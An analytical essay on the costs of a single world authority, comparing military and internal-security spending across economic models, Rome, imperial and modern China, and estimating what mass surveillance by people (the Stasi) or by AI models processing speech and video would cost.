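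A single protector saves resources only if it can do the job with fewer soldiers than many protectors would need. In *Regional hierarchy*, Lake (2009) argues that producing order has economies of scale and that order in one country benefits its neighbours. Both effects could persist under a world authority, since a police force that breaks up an arms-smuggling ring in one province also protects the next. The effect in Lake's 2007 study carries over less easily, because the states he studied accepted American authority in return for protection against external threats. A singleton would have no external threats to protect states from, though it could still protect them from one another.

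### How big should a state be?

Economists who study the size of countries start from a different trade-off. In *On the Number and Size of Nations*, Alesina and Spolaore (1997) set the savings from sharing one government among many people against the cost of making people with different preferences live under the same policies. In the basic version, preferences range evenly along a line, each country has one government at the middle of its stretch, and people are worse off the further they are from it. If n equal countries divide the line, the average cost per head is

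k × n + b / (4n)

where k is the cost of running one government, spread over the whole world's population, and b measures how much people mind being far from their government. With invented values of k = 1 and b = 16, one world state costs 5 a head, two states cost 4, and four states cost 5 again. A single state saves on ministries, but its distant subjects lose more than it saves.

Alesina and Spolaore find that independent choices usually produce too many countries. In the invented example, people at the very edge of a country each bear a cost of 6 with two countries and about 5.7 with three, so they prefer three. But a third country would raise the average cost from 4 to about 4.3, because everybody would be paying for another government. The working-paper version of *On the Number and Size of Nations* adds that suitable redistribution could correct this. In effect, people near the centre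 would pay people at the edge to stay, which is one of the payments Lake counts as governance cost.

The basic model has no armies, and borders move without a fight. Adding armies can reverse the result. If the two states in the example had to spend more than 1 per head on arming against each other, one world state would be cheaper. The saving on arms has to be weighed against the cost of diversity, which does not appear in military budgets.

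A strict account of resources includes only part of the diversity cost b, though how much is not obvious. A person who has to live under an unwelcome school curriculum is worse off, but that alone uses up no resources. Resources are used up when such people resist and the authority has to police them, or when they spend time and money trying to change the policy. The diversity cost would also be lower if the authority decided only a few matters. A singleton that banned private armies but left schools, religion and most taxes to its regions would make people share only one policy, and most of them might not mind it much. In the example, if b fell below 8, one state would be cheaper than two even without any saving on arms.

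Two further results from Alesina and Spolaore suggest a difficulty for world government. Democratisation leads to secessions, and economic integration raises the number of countries, presumably because a small country with open markets does not need a large home market. A successful singleton would keep trade open and end the threat of invasion, so regions would have less reason to belong to a large state. It could thereby increase the demand for independence, which it would then have to refuse or buy off. An autocratic singleton might be less responsive to that demand but no cheaper. The Tufts Daily's *Economics of the size of nations* (2005) notes that rulers who care little about their subjects' preferences may build inefficiently large countries and empires.

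### One protector or several?

Alesina and Spolaore's basic model treats government as a service that people share, whereas Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, treat it as a business that can rob its customers. As in Grossman's model, people either produce and guard their output, here as peasants, or prey on those who do, as bandits. By hiring guards, a ruler can protect peasants more efficiently than they can protect themselves. He also needs an elite corps, the praetorians, to supervise the guards and help collect tribute. He keeps whatever he can extract after paying his staff, and he cannot credibly promise to take less.

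In Konrad and Skaperdas's numerical examples, each person has one unit of effort. The table gives the results, leaving out the cost of the praetorians for now.

| Who provides protection | Output per head of population | Each peasant keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (anarchy) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One ruler, no better than bandits at taking crops | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| One ruler, better than bandits at taking crops | 0.30 | 0.15 |
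| Many competing lords, with free entry | about 0.25 | 0.25 |

A single ruler raises output in both cases, because banditry stops. Peasants are no better off, and they are worse off when the ruler is the better thief, because they then put two thirds of their effort into hiding and guarding crops instead of half. Output falls below its level in anarchy if the praetorians make up more than a sixth of the population under the more extractive ruler or, by the same equations, more than three eighths under the less extractive one. A real elite corps would be far smaller, but in the model it also stands for administration and other overheads, including the cost of keeping guards loyal.

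Competition between lords wastes the whole gain because each lord hires warriors to hold his territory and seize more. New lords enter as long as lordship pays better than farming, until warriors, guards and courtiers consume what bandits used to take. This waste is the strongest argument in any of these models for having one protector. Competition ordinarily helps customers because they can leave a bad supplier, but the peasants are tied to their land and lords compete for them by force.

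The result depends on free entry and on peasants who cannot move, but today founding a new state is hard and some people can emigrate. Many governments also answer to voters, whom the model leaves out. States spend 2.5 percent of world output on their militaries, which is far less than government adds to output. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much a world of modern states wastes.

A world authority would have to spend resources on keeping challengers out, and the more it extracted from its subjects, the more a challenger could hope to win. Konrad and Skaperdas move from one ruler to many because large profits attract challengers, but their single ruler spends nothing to stop them. A world authority would also lack a restraint that ordinary protection firms have. Skaperdas points out in a related paper that employees of Brinks, the security company, could extort money from their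 clients if they did not fear lawsuits and prison. Nobody outside a world authority could sue it, so any such restraint would have to come from its own courts, voters and officials.

Self-government could last in a world with no predatory lords. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, peasants do best when they govern and defend themselves in small groups, but Konrad and Skaperdas found no case in which such groups survived among predatory lords, because external defence took too much of their resources. Even without predators, self-governing groups would not grow into a world state by voluntary effort. In a group of k people, each contributor receives only 1/k of the benefit of a contribution, so larger groups protect themselves less. A self-governing world authority would therefore need compulsory taxes and officials, who could misuse the money.

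## Could a single authority disarm?

Most advocates of world government have wanted to put armed force under one command, not abolish it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert Einstein called in 1946 for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. The abbé de Saint-Pierre, whose plan for a federation of Europe's princes Rousseau discussed, expected members to take up arms together, at common expense, against any state that defied the federation. The medieval poet Dante came closer to imagining a world at peace. He argued that a universal monarch would own everything, so would have nothing left to want, and could keep kings within their borders, though the monarch would still need some means of doing so.

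The earlier break-even calculations used cuts of 80, 50 and 20 percent in military spending under a singleton. Which cut is realistic depends on how much organised violence would continue without outside enemies and how easily a province could build its own army.

### Waltz's world civil war

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a world government would need a great deal of force, because states will hand power to it only if it can protect them. The stronger the states are, the more force it would need to protect them from one another. But a strong government would also be worth capturing and dangerous to leave in someone else's hands, so Waltz concluded that the prospect of world government would lead states to prepare for a world civil war.

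Suppose, as an invented example, that ten provinces each spend 1 a year on their forces, and that the centre has to be stronger than any three of them combined. The centre then has to spend a little over 3, so total spending rises from 10 under rivalry to about 13. If the provinces each cut their spending to 0.1, the centre needs only a little over 0.3 and the total falls to about 1.3. The size of the central force therefore depends mainly on how far the provinces disarm. Waltz's argument implies that they would be reluctant to disarm, because a disarmed province cannot resist if its enemies take over the centre.

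Waltz's argument about civil war applies best when a world government is being founded or is weak. An authority that its provinces could defeat would not be a singleton. Once the provinces have disarmed, any that prepared for civil war would have to build an army from almost nothing, while the centre would already have one. Waltz's argument is then a reason for the centre to keep enough force to stop anyone from starting to rearm.

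Waltz also pointed out that civil wars can be as destructive as wars between states, citing examples such as the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which by some estimates killed 20 million people. Later data support him for the decades after 1945. James Fearon and David Laitin, in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), counted 25 wars between states from 1945 to 1999, with about 3.3 million battle deaths, and 127 civil wars that killed at least 16.2 million people. The second figure covers more than battle deaths, so the true gap is smaller. An earlier starting date would also greatly increase the toll of wars between states, because the two world wars killed about 60 million people.

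### Would rebels manage without foreign help?

The main reply to Waltz is that many rebels depend on foreign states, which give them money and weapons and let them retreat across a border. Under a singleton, there would be no foreign states to do this. *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (2001), by Daniel Byman and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, found that state support had played a major role in 44 of the 74 insurgencies it examined from the 1990s. Idean Salehyan's *Rebels without Borders* (2009) found that more than half of the rebel groups active since 1945 had used territory in other countries.

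If none of those 44 insurgencies could have survived without a foreign state, the other 30, about 40 percent of the total, would still have taken place. This is the most favourable estimate for a singleton, because some of the 44 would have carried on at a lower level with other funding. The end of the Cold War provides a rough test, because the superpowers stopped paying for most of their clients' wars. The number of armed conflicts fell by about 40 percent in the decade after its peak in the early 1990s. But peacekeeping also expanded in those years, and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had helped to create the peak, so the loss of sponsors explains only part of the fall.

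But foreign states also help governments fight rebels, as they do in most of today's civil wars that involve foreign troops. A singleton would have to replace that help with its own soldiers.

Losing foreign suppliers would limit what rebels could do more than it would limit their numbers. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimates that civilians own more than 800 million firearms, so a rebellion that needs only rifles could start in most places. Anti-aircraft missiles and artillery shells need factories, which are harder to hide than rifles. Rebels would also be less safe in their refuges, because the authority's police could follow them from one province into the next without starting a war. They could still hide in a badly governed province, however. Fearon and Laitin attribute most civil wars to poor and weak governments that cannot police their own countryside, and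 a world authority would have to police all of those areas itself.

The evidence therefore favours the reply in the case of large conventional rebellions, which a single authority could make rare by disarming its provinces. Small insurgencies would probably become less common but not disappear.

### Rome

The Roman Empire, the nearest ancient case of one authority over many peoples, had more soldiers per head than today's world of rival states. Under the emperor Tiberius, its army had 25 legions of about 5,000 men each and auxiliary troops of roughly the same total strength, or about 250,000 soldiers in all. If the empire had 60 million people, a common estimate, there was one soldier for every 240. The world today has around 20 million active soldiers among 8.2 billion people, or one for every 410.

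The empire also spent a larger share of public money on its army than states do today. In modern reconstructions, which rest on known pay rates and rough guesses about output, the army takes between half and three quarters of the imperial budget. That is something like 2 to 4 percent of the empire's output, compared with 2.5 percent for states today.

Much of that army faced foreigners. The historian Tacitus listed where the legions were stationed in AD 23, and inscriptions allow a similar count for the mid-second century.

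| Location | Legions, AD 23 | Legions, mid-second century |
|---|---|---|
| Rhine | 8 | 4 |
| Danube frontier | 4 | 10 |
| Eastern frontier | 4 | 6 |
| Britain | 0 | 3 |
| Spain, Egypt, North Africa, Dalmatia, Judaea | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 28 |

The provinces in the fifth row had no powerful state on their borders, so their legions are the best available measure of the force Rome used to hold down its subjects. These legions made up 36 percent of the total in AD 23 and 18 percent a little over a century later. Spain had three legions in AD 23, when Rome had only recently finished conquering it, and one at the later date. Judaea went from none to two after its revolts. If the whole army cost 3 percent of output, the legions in these provinces cost 0.5 to 1.1 percent, or 22 to 43 percent of the share of output that the world spends on its militaries today.

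That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Tacitus described the eight legions on the Rhine as a reserve against both the Germans and the Gauls, who were Roman subjects. Counting half of those legions as a garrison for Gaul raises the internal share in AD 23 from 36 to 52 percent. Frontier legions also put down rebels elsewhere. When Judaea revolted in AD 66, the governor of Syria marched in with a legion from the eastern frontier, and after he failed Rome sent a larger army. An empire without frontiers would have had to pay separately for a reserve against revolts. But the North African legions spent years chasing raiders from beyond Roman territory, a task a world authority would not have.

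Growing outside threats moved the Roman Empire's rulers as well as its soldiers. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, note that emperors spent less and less time in Rome as these threats grew from the middle of the second century, and that they set up new capitals near the frontiers rather than in the empire's largest cities, apart from Antioch. The three also argue that a central army has to dominate any regional armies, because empires with two or more military centres of similar strength either behaved like several states or broke up. A singleton that spread its residual force evenly among regional commands could run the same risk, which sets a minimum size for the central part of the force.

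### Imperial China and divided Europe

China and western Europe are about the same size. One ruler governed all of China for 1,008 of the 1,800 years after AD 0, but no empire after Rome united much of Europe for more than a few decades. Ko and colleagues built a model to explain this difference and work out its cost to each region.

In the model, a continent is a line with people spread evenly along it. Each ruler chooses a capital and buys an army. The army gets weaker with distance from the capital, and its cost rises with the square of its size. Invaders may come from one end of the line or both, and they do less damage the further they advance. If too few people are protected from invaders, there is a revolution. When two rulers share the continent, the border lies where their armies are equally strong, so a bigger army brings in more land and taxpayers.

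With no outside threat, a single ruler buys no army. Two rulers still arm, because each would otherwise lose land to the other. By the model's equations, each of two equal states then spends a share of its revenue equal to half the distance between their capitals, with the length of the continent counted as 1. That distance is

d = (y / 4θβ²)^(1/3)

where y is the continent's taxable income, θ is the cost of arms, and β is the rate at which an army weakens with distance. If the capitals are half a continent apart, each state spends a quarter of its revenue on an army, and the border stays in the middle, where it would have been if neither had armed. Better roads, which lower β, make the rivals spend more, because a slightly larger army then moves the border further.

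The single ruler's army falls to zero only because the model leaves out the use of soldiers against the ruler's own subjects. In the published version, subjects can revolt only if they lack protection from invaders, and the ruler cannot use force to stop them. The model therefore shows how much rivalry adds to the cost of arms, but not how much force a single ruler needs at home.

An empire can meet a severe outside threat from one direction more easily than two rival states could, because it can draw on the whole continent's revenue. But threats from both ends can favour separate states, because one army based in the capital has to reach two distant frontiers. China's main danger came from the steppe to the north, while Western Europe faced Vikings, Magyars and Arabs on different sides.

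Tax records fit the prediction that unity would be cheaper. Ko and colleagues report the following revenue per head, in grams of silver:

| | 1700 | 1750 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10.4 | 11.8 | 9.2 |
| European average | 52.1 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| England | 91.9 | 109.1 | 172.3 |

Silver was probably worth more in China, so it helps to compare taxes with the cost of bare subsistence as well. In 1750 taxes took 6 percent of that cost in China and 27 percent in Europe. By this measure, China paid for its whole government, including an army on the steppe frontier, with taxes less than a quarter as heavy as Europe's.

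The tax gap doesn't measure the difference in military spending. European states spent heavily on war and war debts, but the figures cover all taxes and omit the unofficial fees that Chinese officials collected. Ko and colleagues give no figures for army sizes. The gap supports the claim that rivalry was expensive, but it doesn't show what share of the saving came from smaller forces.

### What unity cost China

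Unity made disasters larger. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that each killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe, although all such death tolls are highly speculative. China's population fell by roughly 30 million, to 75 million, during the Mongol invasions of the thirteenth century, and the fall of the Mongols' own dynasty may have reduced it again by up to a quarter. Disease and hunger killed most of the victims of such wars, and both spread when a government that ran everything collapsed.

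In the model, an empire spends less on arms than rival states do, which also leaves it more vulnerable to invaders. Rival states arm against each other, so they buy more protection than they need against invaders. An empire protects only as many people as it must to avoid a revolution, and may find it cheaper to keep the rest from rebelling with low taxes.

Rare disasters can cancel a large yearly saving. If a collapse kills 30 percent of the population once in 300 years, the average loss is 0.1 percent of the population a year. At the value of a life that Coe and Dalton use, about 150 times income per head, that equals 15 percent of income every year. Nobody knows what multiple would suit medieval peasants, and the losses from Europe's own disasters would have to be subtracted. Still, the tax saving was not obviously larger than the added loss from disasters.

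A single world authority would face no outside invaders like the steppe nomads who threatened China. But Ko and colleagues note that rebellions and political collapses could produce the same kind of shock. One of the empire's own generals started the An Lushan rebellion, one of China's deadliest wars. A world authority would also have no neighbour to take in refugees or restore order.

The threat from steppe nomads may also have helped hold China together. Using records from 220 BC to AD 1839, Ko and colleagues find that each additional nomadic attack in a decade was associated with a rise of 6 to 8 percentage points in the long-run probability that China was united. China averaged 2.5 attacks a decade, so the effect is substantial. The relationship is statistical, and other factors, such as the examinations that selected officials, also contributed to unity. If it holds, a singleton would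 lose some of the cohesion that a common enemy provides and might need more force, or more generous terms, to keep its provinces.

Qing China in the century after 1755 is the closest thing to an experiment in disarmament. The dynasty conquered the Zunghar khanate, the last great nomadic empire in Asia, that year, and its real military spending then shrank steadily until the 1850s. When the Taiping Rebellion broke out in 1850, the dynasty needed fourteen years and new armies raised by provincial officials to defeat it, which suggests that it had cut spending too far to be safe. But the evidence is imperfect, because China still faced foreign powers, having lost the Opium War to Britain a few years before the rebellion, and spending may have fallen through neglect as well as the loss of an enemy.

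### China's two budgets

China governs about a sixth of the world's people and publishes budgets for both defence and public security, so it seems well suited to comparing the cost of force at home with the cost of force against outsiders. Its headline figures, however, are misleading. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) lists 1,910 billion yuan for defence in 2026, up 7 percent, and 258 billion for public security, up 5.9 percent. Free Malaysia Today's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026) converts the defence figure to $276.8 billion. Taken at face value, these figures mean that China spends more than seven times as much on its military as on its police.

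But those are the central government's budgets, and local governments pay for most policing. MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026) explains that the central budget pays for most defence, and that the ministry publishes no national spending targets by category. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* notes that the 2025 budget report breaks down only some categories, and only at the central level.

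Zhu (2025) reported in the newspaper China Youth Daily that China planned to spend 1,545 billion yuan on public security in 2025. This figure should be treated with some caution because it is a plan, and the ministry does not normally publish such targets. National defence spending that year was about 1,815 billion yuan, calculated from the 2026 national defence budget of 1.94 trillion and the 6.9 percent increase in CCTV+'s *China-Defense Spending Arrangement* (2026). So China planned to spend about 85 fen on public security for each yuan it spent on defence.

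Even that ratio depends on how particular forces are classified. The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force under military command, but its budget, about 145 billion yuan in 2022, is counted under public security. Emergency management has a separate budget, although its ministry took over firefighters from the armed police and has some responsibility for public order in a crisis. The table shows how reclassifying each one changes the ratio.

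| What counts as internal security, 2025 | Internal, billion yuan | Defence, billion yuan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central budget only | 244 | 1,785 | 0.14 |
| National budget, official categories | 1,545 | 1,815 | 0.85 |
| Armed police moved to defence | 1,400 | 1,960 | 0.71 |
| Disaster and emergency management added | 1,960 | 1,815 | 1.08 |

The last row could be used to argue that China fears its own people more than foreigners, and the first row to argue the opposite. Neither budget is complete. The public-security total excludes the Ministry of State Security, which works both at home and abroad, and outside analysts generally think that real defence spending is well above the official figure. Most of the public-security money pays for ordinary policing, courts and justice.

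China's armed police are the most useful comparison for a residual force. BOFIT's *China's budget promises no major changes from last year* (2026) puts 2025 budget spending of 28.7 trillion yuan at 20.5 percent of GDP, so GDP was about 140 trillion yuan. The armed police therefore cost roughly 0.1 percent of GDP. If every region needed a similar force and nothing else, a singleton would still spend about 4 percent of what the world now spends on its militaries.

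That figure is too low, because the regular army backs up the armed police. In 1989, when the police could not clear the protesters from central Beijing, the government sent in the army. In 2022, China spent more than three times as much per person on internal security in Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang as in the rest of the country. A world authority might govern many more resentful regions than China does, and each would raise its average spending per person.

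Much of the rest of China's defence budget exists because of outside rivals. Defence spending grew by almost half from 2019 to 2025, according to MERICS, while total national spending grew by 20 percent. The danger of rebellion is unlikely to account for that difference.

### How much force would remain?

Rome, imperial China and present-day China all had foreign enemies, so none of them shows how low military spending could go without any. Their frontier armies also served as a reserve against rebels, and a world authority would have to pay for such a reserve solely for internal security. But foreign states also armed or sheltered some of the rebels, so their absence would remove a source of support for rebellion. The historical evidence does not show which effect is larger. Costa Rica has managed without an army since 1949, but it has relied on treaties and friendly powers for help against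 invaders, and a world authority would have no outside power to ask for help.

One of the force's jobs would be fighting insurgents. The American army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggests at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants of the area in revolt. If 1 percent of the world's people lived in such areas, the authority would need about 1.6 million personnel, equal to 8 percent of today's active soldiers. At 5 percent, it would need 8.2 million, or 41 percent. The share of spending would be lower, because fighting guerrillas requires few submarines or missile defences and local police could supply some of the personnel.

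The authority would also have to deter provinces from rearming. Suppose a province with a quarter of world output could secretly spend 1 percent of its output on weapons over twelve months before the authority reacted. That is 0.25 percent of world output, or a tenth of what states now spend on their militaries. If the authority wanted twice the province's strength, it would need a reserve costing about 20 percent of today's military spending. If the province armed at a steady rate and the authority could detect the build-up within one month, the reserve would cost less than 2 percent of today's military spending.

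| Basis for the estimate | Residual force, as a share of today's military effort |
|---|---|
| A force like China's armed police everywhere | 4% |
| Insurgencies affecting 1% to 5% of people | 8–41% |
| Reserve against a rearming province | 2–20% |
| Roman legions away from major frontiers | 22–43% |

These calculations are rough, and the rows overlap because the same soldiers could fight insurgents and deter a province. A reasonable range for a settled singleton is 10 to 40 percent of present military spending, and the best single guess is about 20 percent. The lower end requires provinces without armies, quick detection of weapons production and few regions in revolt. The upper end applies if many people reject the authority or if it cannot detect what its provinces are building.

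In the purchasing-power figures used earlier, a residual force of 10 percent would leave a gross saving of about $4,250 billion a year, and one of 40 percent would leave about $2,840 billion. Internal security spending could then rise by 134 percent in the first case, or 89 percent in the second, before it used up the saving. These estimates assume that the provinces have disarmed. If they keep armies in case the centre falls into hostile hands, the centre has to stay militarily stronger than they are, and total military spending could be as high as it is now or higher.

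## What would it cost to watch everyone?

An authority that notices trouble early needs fewer soldiers, so surveillance could offset part of its own cost. The most complete scheme is the "high-tech panopticon", which Bostrom described in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) when he asked how a civilisation could survive if somebody discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction. He uses the scheme to illustrate how far preventive policing might have to go, without judging whether anyone should build it.

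In Bostrom's scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer" at a 24-hour monitoring station. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which he expects to include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and hides names unless they are needed for an investigation, and both machines and people monitor the officers.

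### Bostrom's $140

Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to about $140, the world could monitor everybody for less than 1 percent of its GDP. The $140 is a threshold, not an estimate of the system's cost, and he gives no breakdown of it. A press article, reposted to a mailing list as *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, changed the figure to $140 for each tag, which is a much lower price. A $140 tag that lasted four years would cost $35 a year, excluding the network, computing and staff.

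At $140 each, watching today's 8.2 billion people would cost $1,148 billion a year. That is just under 1 percent of world GDP, which SIPRI's figures imply is about $115 trillion at market exchange rates. When Bostrom published the paper, the share would have been about 1.2 percent at market rates, and below 1 percent only at purchasing power parity.

A singleton that kept a fifth of today's military spending for a residual force would save only about $282 a person. The panopticon, at one percent of GDP, would use up half of that saving.

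Staff alone could use up the whole $140. Suppose a full-time officer, with a desk, equipment and managers, costs twice the world's output per head, or $28,000 a year. (Average pay is somewhat higher than output per head because fewer than half of the world's people have jobs.) Then $140 a head would pay for one officer per 200 people and leave nothing for the tags. The authority would also have to put sensors in buildings and vehicles, keep police within reach of everyone, and supervise the officers.

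Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce the cost of police, courts and prisons. The Institute for Economics & Peace puts the direct cost of those services and private guards at 1.9 percent of world output. The tags would have to cut that spending by more than half to recover 1 percent of output. This is a lot to expect, since police also direct traffic and courts also settle contract disputes. People who escaped being robbed or injured would gain too, though. Independent states could buy the same tags to fight crime, so this saving does not require a single authority.

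### Surveillance by people

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, shows what it takes to watch a population with people instead of machines. Its officers inspected mail, eavesdropped on critics and secretly broke into their homes, according to BStU, the agency that opened the Stasi's files to the public. The Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook based on those files, puts the full-time staff at 91,015 on 31 October 1989. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the Stasi also had about 189,000 informers that year, in a country of 16 million.

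| | East Germany, 1989 | Ratio to population | Same ratio for 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 91,015 | 1 to 176 | 47 million |
| Those in operational work | about 46,400 | 1 to 345 | 24 million |
| Informers | 189,000 | 1 to 85 | 97 million |

A world Stasi would therefore have more than twice as many full-time staff as the world now has active soldiers. At $28,000 each, the staff would cost about $1,300 billion a year, or 57 percent of what a singleton would save by cutting military spending by 80 percent. Even if the informers were unpaid, at two hours a week each they would use as much labour as another five to six million full-time employees.

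The Stasi's budget was roughly 4 billion East German marks in 1989, or 250 marks per inhabitant. Its staff numbers are easier to scale up than its budget, because the mark had no market exchange rate.

The comparison probably overstates what a singleton would need. About 5.6 percent of the Stasi's staff worked on passport control and searches for wanted people, and others spied abroad. A singleton would have no foreign borders to control or foreign governments to spy on. It would still need support staff, who made up much of the Stasi's payroll, including guards and security staff (22 percent) and typists (nearly 7 percent). But the staff bill leaves out the economic damage informers do by making people distrust one another.

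The Stasi's staff and informers could not have watched everybody at once, although BStU credits them with making total surveillance of East German society possible. Following one person through 16 waking hours a day takes 5,840 hours a year, more than three full-time jobs. A human service therefore has to concentrate on suspects and rely on tips about everyone else. Bostrom's tags would monitor everybody all the time and, if his $140 figure proved achievable, would cost slightly less than a world Stasi.

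The Stasi also shows that a surveillance service can keep growing without a matching increase in danger. Gieseke (1999), in *Genossen erster Kategorie*, reports that its staff grew from about 22,000 in 1960 to 91,000 in 1989, or 5 percent a year, while the police stayed at around 100,000 and the army at around 150,000. If a world Stasi grew at that rate while world output grew at 3 percent, its share of output would double in about 36 years, to roughly the share the world spends on its militaries today.

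According to the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's handbook, the Stasi's staff grew fastest during détente, when relations with the West were improving. Staff numbers rose by 123 percent between 1968 and 1982. Better equipment did not reduce the need for people; the department that tapped telephones grew by 271 percent over the same period. In 1983, with the economy in trouble, the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a freeze on staff numbers. Annual growth fell from about 4 percent to under 2 percent, but numbers kept rising until 1987.

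### Surveillance by machine

Software can read what people say for very little money. Suppose that each person says 15,000 words a day, which is roughly what studies with wearable recorders have found. Language models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so this comes to 20,000 tokens a day, or 7.3 million a year. The Oxford researcher Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gives a sample price from March 2025 of $0.15 for input, which by the industry's convention means per million tokens. Zhu finds that posted prices for the same models have fallen by only about 10 percent a year, so that price is still a reasonable guide:

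8.2 billion people × 7.3 million tokens × $0.15 per million tokens = about $9 billion a year

That is $1.10 a person, or less than 0.01 percent of world output. The true cost would be higher, because many languages need more tokens per word than English and a model may have to reread earlier conversation to judge an ambiguous remark. Transcribing the speech would also cost money. Saying 15,000 words a day takes about 100 minutes, so each person produces some 600 hours of speech a year. At an assumed 1 cent an hour, transcription would cost $6 a person, over five times as much as having a model read the text.

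Video costs far more to monitor than speech because a picture takes many more tokens than a word, and the camera keeps running when nobody is speaking. If a model needs 250 tokens for each frame and processes one frame a second for 16 hours a day, it processes 14.4 million tokens a day for each person, 720 times as many as for speech.

| What the model processes | Assumed price per million tokens | Yearly cost per person | Yearly cost for the world |
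|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, small model | $0.15 | $1.10 | $9 billion |
| Speech, stronger model | $5 | $36.50 | $300 billion |
| Video, one frame every ten seconds, small model | $0.15 | $79 | $650 billion |
| Video, one frame a second, small model | $0.15 | $788 | $6,500 billion |

The figure in the last row is more than twice the world's military spending, and it covers only one camera per person, while Bostrom's tag has several. Video also takes up much more storage than transcribed speech. At one megabit per second, a year of one person's waking hours fills about 2.6 terabytes. At an assumed $20 a terabyte, the disks for a single copy would cost about $53, more than a third of Bostrom's $140. A year of one person's transcribed speech takes up about 33 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store.

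A sensible designer would have a small program on the tag discard most of the video and send only, say, 1 percent to the language model. This would cut the bill from $788 to about $8, plus the cost of running the small program. But the quality of the monitoring would then depend mostly on that program, which would be much less capable than the language model. The price of watching everyone therefore depends heavily on how carefully the authority wants to watch.

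### How fast will the price fall?

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, a model released in January 2025 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did equally well at 0.04 cents a question. If the same rate applied to video monitoring, its cost would fall from $788 to about $61 in a year and to less than $5 in two.

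But these results are about answering exam questions. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) covers five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. Much of the fall in price on such tests can come from smaller models learning to solve problems that once needed large ones. In the sums above, monitoring already uses a small model, which still has to process every frame. The cost of monitoring therefore depends more on the price of processing a fixed amount of data than on the price of a correct answer to a hard question.

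The rate also varies over time and between tests. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found rates between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for the leading models.

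Zhu's quality-adjusted price index falls much more slowly, by about half each year. The index is sensitive to the choice of tests, and leaving out those with signs that models had seen the questions in training changed it by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total fall of 0.73. For the hardware itself, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 49 percent a year.

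These rates give very different dates for reaching Bostrom's threshold. The table shows how long the $788 video bill would take to fall to $140, which would leave nothing for tags, storage or staff.

| Measure | Yearly fall in price | Time to reach $140 |
|---|---|---|
| Given test score, Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 8 months |
| Given test score, Gundlach and colleagues | 5-fold to 10-fold | 9 to 13 months |
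| Quality-adjusted price, Zhu | 2.1-fold | 2.4 years |
| Computing power per dollar, Epoch AI | 1.5-fold | 4.3 years |
| Posted price of the same model, Zhu | 1.1-fold | 17 years |

The hardware rate is the safest guide for a system that has to process a fixed amount of video, and better software should make the cost fall faster. On that basis, the processing cost will probably drop below $140 a person within five years. An authority that ran its own chips could also avoid paying a supplier's profit.

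Buying enough chips might be a bigger problem than the price of each one. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon run at the same time, assuming cheap models, or about one for every four people. Monitoring a person's speech would take a small part of an agent's time, but monitoring video all day could take all of it. An authority that tried to buy that much computing at once would drive up the price for itself and everyone else.

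### The cost of false alarms

If monitoring the world's 8.2 billion people led to the wrongful investigation of just one person in a thousand each year, 8.2 million people would be wrongly investigated annually.

Real plotters would be far fewer. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easy means of mass destruction whatever the penalty. One in a million is 8,200 people, so even a system that caught them all would investigate 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public might strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse only one person in 10,000 each year.

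A yearly error rate of one in a thousand would also be hard to achieve. If the software judged each wearer once a minute for 16 hours a day, it would make about 350,000 judgements per person each year. To meet that error rate, it could raise only one false alarm in roughly 350 million judgements. At a rate of one in a million, it would raise 2.9 billion false alarms a year worldwide. In practice the errors would cluster, because the software would keep misreading the same people, such as chemistry teachers and pest controllers. Fewer people would therefore come under suspicion, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

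The cost of checking the alarms depends on how many there are and how long each one takes. The table assumes that a full-time investigator works 1,800 hours a year and costs $28,000.

| False alarms | Work on each | Staff needed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 people a year | 40 hours | 180,000 | $5 billion |
| One per 1,000 people a year | 900 hours | 4.1 million | $115 billion |
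| One per person a year | 10 minutes | 760,000 | $21 billion |
| One per person a week | 10 minutes | 39 million | $1,100 billion |

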